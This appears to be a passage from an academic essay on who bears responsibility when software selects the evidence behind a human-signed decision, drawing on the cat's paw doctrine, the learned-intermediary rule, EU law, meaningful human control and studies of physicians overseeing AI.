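American courts had already dealt with cases in which people selected the information behind someone else's decision. In 2004 Proctor Hospital in Illinois dismissed Vincent Staub, a technician who also served in the Army Reserve. Two of his supervisors were hostile to his military duties. One had given him a disciplinary warning for leaving his work area, under a rule that Staub said did not exist, and the other later reported that he had disobeyed the warning. Linda Buck, the hospital's head of human resources, was not hostile to his duties, but she decided to dismiss him after reviewing his personnel file. When Staub complained that the warning had been made up, she discussed this with a colleague but didn't ask the supervisor who had issued it.

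A jury found the hospital liable under a federal law that protects members of the armed forces from discrimination at work. An appeals court overturned the verdict because Buck had not relied entirely on the supervisors. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), holding that an employer is liable if a supervisor, out of hostility to military service, does something intended to cause a punishment such as dismissal, and that act is a proximate cause of the punishment. A proximate cause is one close enough for the law to count.

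Lawyers call this the "cat's paw" theory, after a fable in which a monkey persuades a cat to pull chestnuts out of a fire. The hospital argued that Buck's judgement should protect it from liability. The Court replied that an injury can have several proximate causes, and that her judgement did not stop the supervisors' acts from being one of them. This is compatible with Hart and Honoré's account, because Buck acted freely but, if Staub was right, did not know that her file contained a false accusation.

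The hospital also wanted protection for employers whose managers investigate for themselves. The Court accepted that an employer is not liable if the investigation leads to a dismissal for reasons unrelated to the supervisor's biased act. But an investigation that relies on facts from the biased supervisor doesn't protect the employer, because the employer has then delegated part of the fact-finding to him. Buck's file review was of little use for the same reason as the officer's careful reading of four documents. Buck and the officer each needed information from outside the selection to correct it.

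The doctrine is still a poor fit for a document filter that drops letters by mistake, because it requires someone who acted with a forbidden motive and intended the outcome, and a program has no motive. It could fit a manager who deliberately set a screening tool to hide reservists' best references from the person who hires. The doctrine also makes the employer liable, and the Supreme Court's ruling didn't decide whether the supervisors were liable themselves. In the claims case, similar reasoning would prevent the agency from using the officer's honesty as a defence, but it wouldn't make the firm pay.

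### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

The learned-intermediary rule, which most US states apply to prescription drugs, favours the supplier of information. A manufacturer normally has to warn users about a product's dangers, but the maker of a prescription drug generally satisfies this duty by adequately warning the doctor, even if the patient never hears of the danger. If a doctor knows that a drug is risky for people with kidney disease and prescribes it to such a patient anyway, the patient's claim is against the doctor.

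A federal appeals court named the rule in 1966. Courts justify it by pointing out that the doctor knows both the drug and the patient, so he can weigh the risk for that person in a way the manufacturer can't. He is also free not to prescribe. In many states, a patient whose doctor was not adequately warned must also prove that a better warning would have changed the prescription. This resembles the question of whether the specialist's letter would have changed the officer's mind.

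The justification limits the rule. The American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law would require a direct warning to patients if the manufacturer has reason to know that doctors won't be in a position to reduce the risk, as in a mass vaccination where nobody examines each patient. The Supreme Court of Canada made the condition more explicit in a 1995 case about breast implants that ruptured, holding that a manufacturer can rely on the doctor only if the doctor knows nearly as much as it does. This manufacturer had not told surgeons everything it knew.

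The law is largely unsettled on whether the learned intermediary rule covers software that advises doctors, let alone software that chooses documents for officials. By analogy, the firm would have a good defence if its manual warned of omissions, its screen listed the missing documents, and the officer had time to open them. A warning that the system "may omit relevant evidence" would be much less useful on its own than a drug warning. A doctor who learns that a drug harms patients with kidney disease can test the patient's kidneys, but an officer who can't open the full file has no comparable check. The warning may also reach only the manager who bought the system, in which case the officer who signs the decision never becomes a learned intermediary.

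### Whether the signature protects the selector

| Rule | Who may be liable or have duties | When a human signature protects the party that selected the information |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | The firm that produced the score, if it is a controller | When the signer's organisation gives real weight to other information |
| AI Act | Provider and deployer | Never by itself, since both must make oversight effective |
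| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturer | Never by itself, if a defect contributed to the harm |
| Agent theory in Mobley's case | Vendor as well as employer | Perhaps when the customer has kept the whole task of choosing (no final ruling yet) |
| Cat's paw | Employer | When the decision rests on reasons unrelated to the biased input |
| Learned intermediary | Doctor, if careless | When the manufacturer has adequately warned the doctor |

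Under the cat's paw theory, Article 22 and the learned-intermediary rule, a signature isn't enough on its own. The signer's review protects others from liability only if she had information the selector didn't control or knew enough about the risk to act on it. The learned-intermediary rule looks like an exception mainly because it assumes the doctor was informed. It wouldn't protect the firm if the firm had kept quiet about the missing letters.

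Under the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can remain fully liable to a patient whose doctor had all the relevant information and still made a mistake, provided that a defect in the product also contributed to the harm. The directive aims to compensate injured people at the expense of those who sell defective products, so blame matters little. A promise can also affect liability. In the nH Predict lawsuit, for example, the patients rely on the insurer's statement that physicians would make the decisions.

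The claimant's best legal remedy may be to appeal against the refusal, which he can do in most countries. A tribunal that reads the specialist's letter can award the benefit without deciding whether the officer, the agency or a scanning error was at fault. But the appeal deals only with his claim, so it doesn't oblige the firm to change its policy or reveal which other claimants' letters were lost.

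A firm's legal liability can also be almost the reverse of its moral blame. The designer that withheld favourable recommendations to raise the refusal rate was the most blameworthy of the four firms, but its victims lost only money, so the Product Liability Directive would not apply. If it acted on the agency's instructions, it would probably be a processor under the GDPR, and the main duties would fall on the agency. The cat's paw theory and the Workday claims depend on discrimination against a protected group, which a general refusal target may not involve. Some national laws on fraud or deliberate harm might apply to the firm, but the claimant would first have to discover what it had done. An injured patient could have a far easier claim against a firm that had carefully built a diagnostic tool with an unsuspected defect.

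## Conditions under which a signature can carry responsibility

Courts and managers usually examine a signature after something has gone wrong. An agency buying a claims system can ask beforehand what an officer would need in order to be fairly held responsible for a refusal she signs. Philosophers and engineers have mostly discussed this problem under the name "meaningful human control".

### Meaningful human control

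The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and many governments agreed that people must keep such control over lethal force, but nobody had a detailed theory of what it meant. Having a person in the loop was clearly not enough. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) point out that the person's whole task might be to push a button when a light goes on, or that she might influence one part of the process but not a more important part. The benefits officer is in the second position if she decides whether to sign but has no say in which documents she sees.

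Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it could respond to reasons and was the person's own. A man with severe agoraphobia may see a strong reason to go outside and rescue someone but be unable to do it, so his process doesn't respond to reasons. A process that results from brainwashing responds to reasons in a way, but it isn't the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both requirements from one person's mind to a combination of people, software and procedures, and call the first tracking and the second tracing.

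Tracking means that the combination responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts those reasons depend on, and that it would have responded differently if the facts had been different. Their example is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. The claims filter may have a similar fault if it follows past officers' citation habits instead of the importance of the evidence. The agency can test for this without understanding the software, for example by adding a decisive letter from a specialist to each of 200 old files and counting how many of the letters reach the officer's screen.

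Tracking applies to the whole arrangement, so an imperfect filter doesn't necessarily prevent it. Suppose the filter drops 10% of decisive letters, but in 80% of those cases officers open the full file and act on the letter. Only 2% of decisive letters would then have no effect. If the agency raised its quota until nobody had time to open a file, that figure would rise to 10% with no change to the software.

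The tracking condition doesn't guarantee that the reasons are good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. The firm that withheld favourable recommendations to meet the agency's refusal target built a system that closely followed the agency's wishes. The system fails the condition only if the relevant reasons are those in the benefits law, and whether they are is a judgement about what a benefits agency is for.

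Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and recognises her own moral responsibility for its effects. *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of physicians' attitudes to decision-support software, quotes the original requirement that the system's actions should be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" on somebody's part. Philosophers normally trace blame to an earlier choice by the same person, but here blame can also be traced to somebody else. For example, a pilot flies with a collision-avoidance system that he is normally supposed to obey. If he never checked whether the cockpit would let him do his duty, responsibility for a crash may trace back to that omission. If he did check, but the designers had misunderstood their own system, responsibility traces back to them.

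Appointing someone does not satisfy this condition. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that designating the safety driver in the fatal Uber crash as responsible would not have achieved tracing, because she would also have needed suitable training and a technically feasible way to act on her responsibility. Similarly, a benefits agency can't make its officers responsible just by adding responsibility to their job descriptions.

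### When reasons do not settle the choice

Kozlovski's main objection is that tracking seems to assume that the relevant reasons, properly weighed, favour one option, when often they don't. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Perhaps neither is better, but they are hardly equal. If they were equal, a slightly higher salary for the lawyer would settle the matter, and usually it wouldn't. Kozlovski thinks such cases are common, including in decisions about loans, jobs and organ transplants.

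Kozlovski finds that existing proposals for what a system should track don't solve the problem. One is to track only good reasons, but these often fail to settle the choice. Another sets explicit moral limits on what the system may consider, which still leaves several options. A more ambitious proposal ranks reasons, so that a self-driving car can let its owner steer but take over again when she fails to slow down for an obstacle. Giving every reason a number could settle every case, but Kozlovski argues that this might mean inventing a unit of measurement that doesn't exist. He imagines software that calculates the best response to a mutiny from the state of the military unit, the timing and what the soldiers did. More data wouldn't help, because several responses would still be defensible.

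Responsibility is also harder to trace when software gives reasons for a recommendation without explaining why they outweighed the reasons against it. Suppose it recommends giving an organ to patient A because A is younger. The doctor now has a reason in favour of A, but she doesn't know why it prevailed over the reasons in favour of B, so she can't answer for the choice. The software could decline to make a recommendation in such cases, but if they are common, it would be of little use. Otherwise, its designers must build in some way of deciding and tell the doctor which trade-offs it makes.

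The objection shows that a test of tracking can't always require a single correct output. It is much weaker against the requirement that a filter not remove decisive evidence. Suppose that three of the four places on the officer's screen go to obviously important documents, and the last could go to a recent physiotherapy report or to an older letter from an employer about the man's absences. Perhaps nothing settles which is more relevant. But the system has to choose only because it is limited to four documents, and it could show both instead. The specialist's letter is different because it would have reversed the decision.

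When an agency has to choose between defensible standards, it should choose openly and apply the chosen standard to everyone. Kozlovski mentions philosopher Ruth Chang's view that people can settle such choices by committing to one option, and that doing so helps make them who they are. This view suits a person choosing a career better than an officer deciding a stranger's claim.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

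The tracing condition requires only one suitable person, who could be an engineer at the software firm, so the system could satisfy it even if the officer knew nothing about how it worked. To find out whether her signature can carry responsibility, we need conditions that apply to her.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets the following four conditions.

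- Causal power means that she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only what they call a pseudo-option, as does a workplace where nobody acts on her objections.
- Epistemic access means that she knows enough about her situation, including the risk and what would reduce it. She doesn't need perfect knowledge.
- Self-control means that she can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep can remove it, and so can a job so dull that any normal person's mind would wander.
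- Fitting intentions means that she wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An effective overseer must also have fitting intentions. Their example of an overseer who lacks such intentions is a racist who oversees a university's admissions software and overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. His oversight is ineffective, but he is fully responsible for it. An agency that only wanted somebody to blame could therefore ignore its officers' intentions, but the claimant needs an officer who is trying to get the case right.

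The conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. They are therefore hard to use as a pass-or-fail test, but they still help to identify what is missing. When the system removes the letter without trace, the officer may have excellent intentions and self-control, but she lacks epistemic access and cannot gain it by being more conscientious. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise makes effective oversight depend on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether her interventions work.

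Intentions depend partly on the job. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must invite only the best candidates to interview and correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. If the only way to correct it is to invite people who look less suitable, her duties conflict. An officer who has to close claims quickly and look for missing evidence has a similar conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that designers can't prevent people with bad intentions or conflicting interests from overseeing badly, but that satisfying and motivating work could make good intentions more likely.

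### What the signer needs and who should provide it

A signer who depends on a curation policy needs five things to meet these conditions, and each requires something from the designer, the deployer and the signer.

| What the signer needs | Condition it supports | Designer | Deployer | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A record of what the system left out | Epistemic access | Log every selection and list the omitted documents | Keep the list switched on, and audit a sample of omissions | Read the list before deciding |
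| A way to the full file | Epistemic access, causal power | Link each entry to its document | Give officers permission to open it | Open it when the evidence seems incomplete |
| Time | Epistemic access, self-control | Measure how long a proper check takes | Set quotas that allow for it | Report when there isn't enough |
| Authority to refuse | Causal power | Let the signer pause or reject any case | Act on objections and don't punish them | Use it when there is good reason |
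| Reasons for the selection | Epistemic access | Explain the rule and its known failures | Check that the rule suits the work, and train staff | Question a selection that makes no sense |

The table applies van den Hoven's idea of meta-task responsibility to the firm and the agency as well as the officer. The officer has duties of her own, but she can carry out most of them only if the firm and the agency carry out theirs. For example, she can't read a list that the firm didn't build or that the agency switched off. The EU's AI Act will require providers and deployers to carry out some of these duties, though it doesn't expressly mention time or omitted documents.

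A record of omissions also lets the agency find errors that no single officer could see. Suppose a second officer reads the complete file for 100 randomly chosen refusals each month. If 2% of refusals are wrong because the system left something out, the sample has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of including at least one of them. If the rate is 0.15%, the chance is only about 14%. An audit of this size would catch a filter that regularly drops specialists' letters but could easily miss a rare scanning error.

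The claimant may be the best person to catch the rare errors. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) proposes five requirements for the use of AI in medicine. Several, such as traceability and the doctor's retained authority, resemble the items in the table, but the paper also requires transparency towards patients. In the claims case, the refusal letter could list the documents the officer read. The claimant may know that his specialist wrote to the agency, and he could then see that her letter was missing from the list.

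Authority to refuse is easy to grant on paper, but it may not come with the power to change the outcome. In the Dutch childcare benefits case, as Sattlegger and colleagues report, officials told their managers that the procedure was harming people. The department's legal advisers replied in effect that the tax authority was only implementing the law, and nothing changed. The authority labelled between 25,000 and 35,000 people as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and 94% of those labels were wrong. The officials noticed the problem and wanted to correct it, but lacked the causal power to do so.

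Penalties for disagreeing also weaken a signer's authority. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that these doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit, and Sterz and colleagues warn that a person who must file a report after every override may stop overriding. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, proposes that clinicians document their reasons for accepting advice as well as for rejecting it. Agreeing and disagreeing would then take the same effort. At one minute per claim, an officer who closes forty claims a day would spend 40 minutes on this, half of the 80 minutes her quota leaves for opening files. Asking for reasons only when she refuses a claim, whether or not the system recommended refusal, might be a better use of her time.

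Sterz and colleagues list as one aid a tool that chooses which outputs a person should review. It might, for example, set aside job applicants whom the software has evidently treated fairly, which would give the reviewer more time for doubtful cases. But this could bring the original problem back, because the tool follows its own curation policy, and nobody will see an unfair evaluation that it wrongly sets aside. The tool needs a record of omissions as much as the claims filter does.

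### How well physicians oversee a failing system

Even a signer who has the evidence in front of her may not use it well. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI system's help. The researchers told them that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, then made its accuracy fall from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the next ten and zero on the last ten. For the last ten, the picture on the screen also came from a different recording than the sound.

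The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They stayed more accurate than the system after the first block, so they corrected some of its errors, but they did worse than participants who judged the same recordings without help. Afterwards, only six of the 48 said without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

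Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise. Researchers have often recommended this to keep people's judgement independent, but in the last block this group was right 52% of the time, against 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first. Their unaided classifications did not become less accurate over the experiment, but their confidence in them fell, faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led participants to doubt themselves instead of the system.

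The conditions were artificial, and few real systems decline to zero accuracy within 40 cases. The mismatch between picture and sound also makes the last block hard to interpret. But the result is a problem for any agency that plans to rely on its signers to notice faults. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to detect them, because they can monitor many cases at once. If a system were right 96% of the time, the chance of four or more errors in ten cases would be less than one in 2,000. Comparing ten of the system's answers from the second block with confirmed diagnoses would therefore give good evidence of a fault that most participants never noticed.

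In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), an AI system told physicians that some fictitious patients were highly sensitive to a treatment and others were not, although all were equally sensitive. The physicians gave the treatment and saw results that could have shown them the classification was wrong, but they struggled to learn this. Access to the evidence is necessary for a responsible signature, but it may therefore not be enough. This doesn't excuse the officer who ignores a notice about eight unread documents, since reading a letter that contradicts a refusal is easier than inferring a pattern from a series of patients.

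*Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI is still limited and doesn't establish how often such harm occurs in routine practice. The review also reports that AI assistance has increased detection in breast screening and colonoscopy. These findings justify monitoring signers and systems together and give little reason to remove either.

### Reminding physicians of their responsibility

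When information isn't enough, a clear statement of who is responsible might make people more careful. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) tested this in an online simulation with 96 licensed physicians. Each physician diagnosed ten cases adapted from the Chinese medical licensing examination, then received advice from ChatGPT and could revise any diagnosis that differed from it.

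The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to four groups of 24. They told one group that the physician bore full responsibility, and another that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. Physicians in the third group saw reminders about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI, a condition Liu and Wu call dynamic responsibility. The control group received no information about responsibility.

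| Group | Final accuracy | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders at disagreements | 0.717 | 0.040 |
| Full physician responsibility | 0.596 | 0.193 |
| Control | 0.592 | 0.150 |
| Equal sharing | 0.496 | 0.383 |

The reminders led to about one extra correct diagnosis in every ten cases. Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference, but the groups were too small to rule out a gain or loss of about nine percentage points. Physicians under equal sharing were less accurate than the control group, though the difference was not statistically significant (P = .07), and they were clearly worse at judging when they were right. Initial diagnoses were about equally accurate in all groups, so the differences arose when physicians responded to the advice.

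Physicians in the equal-sharing and reminder groups changed their diagnoses more often than physicians in the other groups, but only the reminder group became more accurate. Perhaps equal sharing made physicians readier to adopt the AI's answer, while the reminders made them check which answer was better. Liu and Wu didn't measure how responsible the physicians felt, so a prompt to look again might have worked as well. They also warn that people may ignore the reminders over time.

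The reminders would not have helped the benefits officer. When a physician's diagnosis matched the AI's, the simulation moved directly to the next case. An officer who reads her four documents and then sees the recommendation "refuse" also agrees with the system, so no reminder would appear. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate by Rosenbacke and others that clinicians wrongly accept an AI's confirmation of their own mistake in 5% to 30% of decisions. A reminder triggered by omissions would suit the claims case better. For example, the screen could prompt the officer to look again whenever she is about to refuse for lack of evidence and a document from a doctor is still unread.

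### Accepting responsibility in advance

*From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, recommends deciding before anyone uses a tool whether the vendor, the institution or the clinician is accountable. One way is to have somebody agree to be responsible whatever happens. US medical regulators have come close to this. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) quotes a 2024 Federation of State Medical Boards policy, which states that "the physician is ultimately responsible for the use of AI". The policy also acknowledges that physicians may be unable to explain how a complex system reached its recommendation.

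The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens defended a more radical version in 2015, in reply to Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons. They proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for everything a military robot did, even if nothing except this agreement connected her to its actions. She would gain the prestige of her office and in exchange give up some of her freedom to events she couldn't predict.

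People already promise to answer for outcomes they don't control. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan must repay it if the friend defaults, even if she had no influence over how he spent the money. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account of ownership also gives the idea some support. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows the result will be random, so she can't blame the coin. Likewise, an agency head who knowingly adopts an unpredictable system can't later blame someone else for its errors. If she signed to accept responsibility for whatever the system did, claimants would always know whom to approach, and she would have a strong motive to inspect the system first.

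But a promise gives the signer neither knowledge nor control. If the agency added a clause to every officer's contract in which she accepted responsibility for all refusals she signed, she still couldn't see the specialist's letter and would be no better able to recover it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven warn that attributing responsibility without the relevant kind of control can be unfair and hard to enforce in court. The clause would recreate the moral crumple zone with the officer's consent, and would leave her worse off in one respect, because the agency could answer her complaint by producing her signature. Her consent also means little if the alternative was losing her job.

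Champagne and Tonkens require the person who signs to have high standing, which answers part of this objection. The head of the agency chose or approved the system, and she can reduce the risk her promise would cover by lowering the quota, paying for audits or cancelling the contract. But she would already be responsible for much of that risk without a promise, so the blank cheque adds most when everyone took reasonable care, as with the misread letterhead.

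In those cases, her promise can oblige her to explain the error, correct it, pay compensation and perhaps resign. It can't make her blameworthy, because she did nothing wrong, just as guaranteeing a loan doesn't make someone guilty of the borrower's default. The promise still helps the claimant, who mainly needs an explanation and his money. But it shouldn't release the firm, which remains to blame for anything it did carelessly.

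An officer could fairly accept a more limited responsibility if she stated what her signature covered. She might sign a refusal with the note "decided on 4 of 12 documents, selected by software; the other 8 not read". She would then answer for her judgement of the four documents and for her decision not to open the rest. A tribunal that saw this note on a refusal for lack of evidence would know which documents to ask for.
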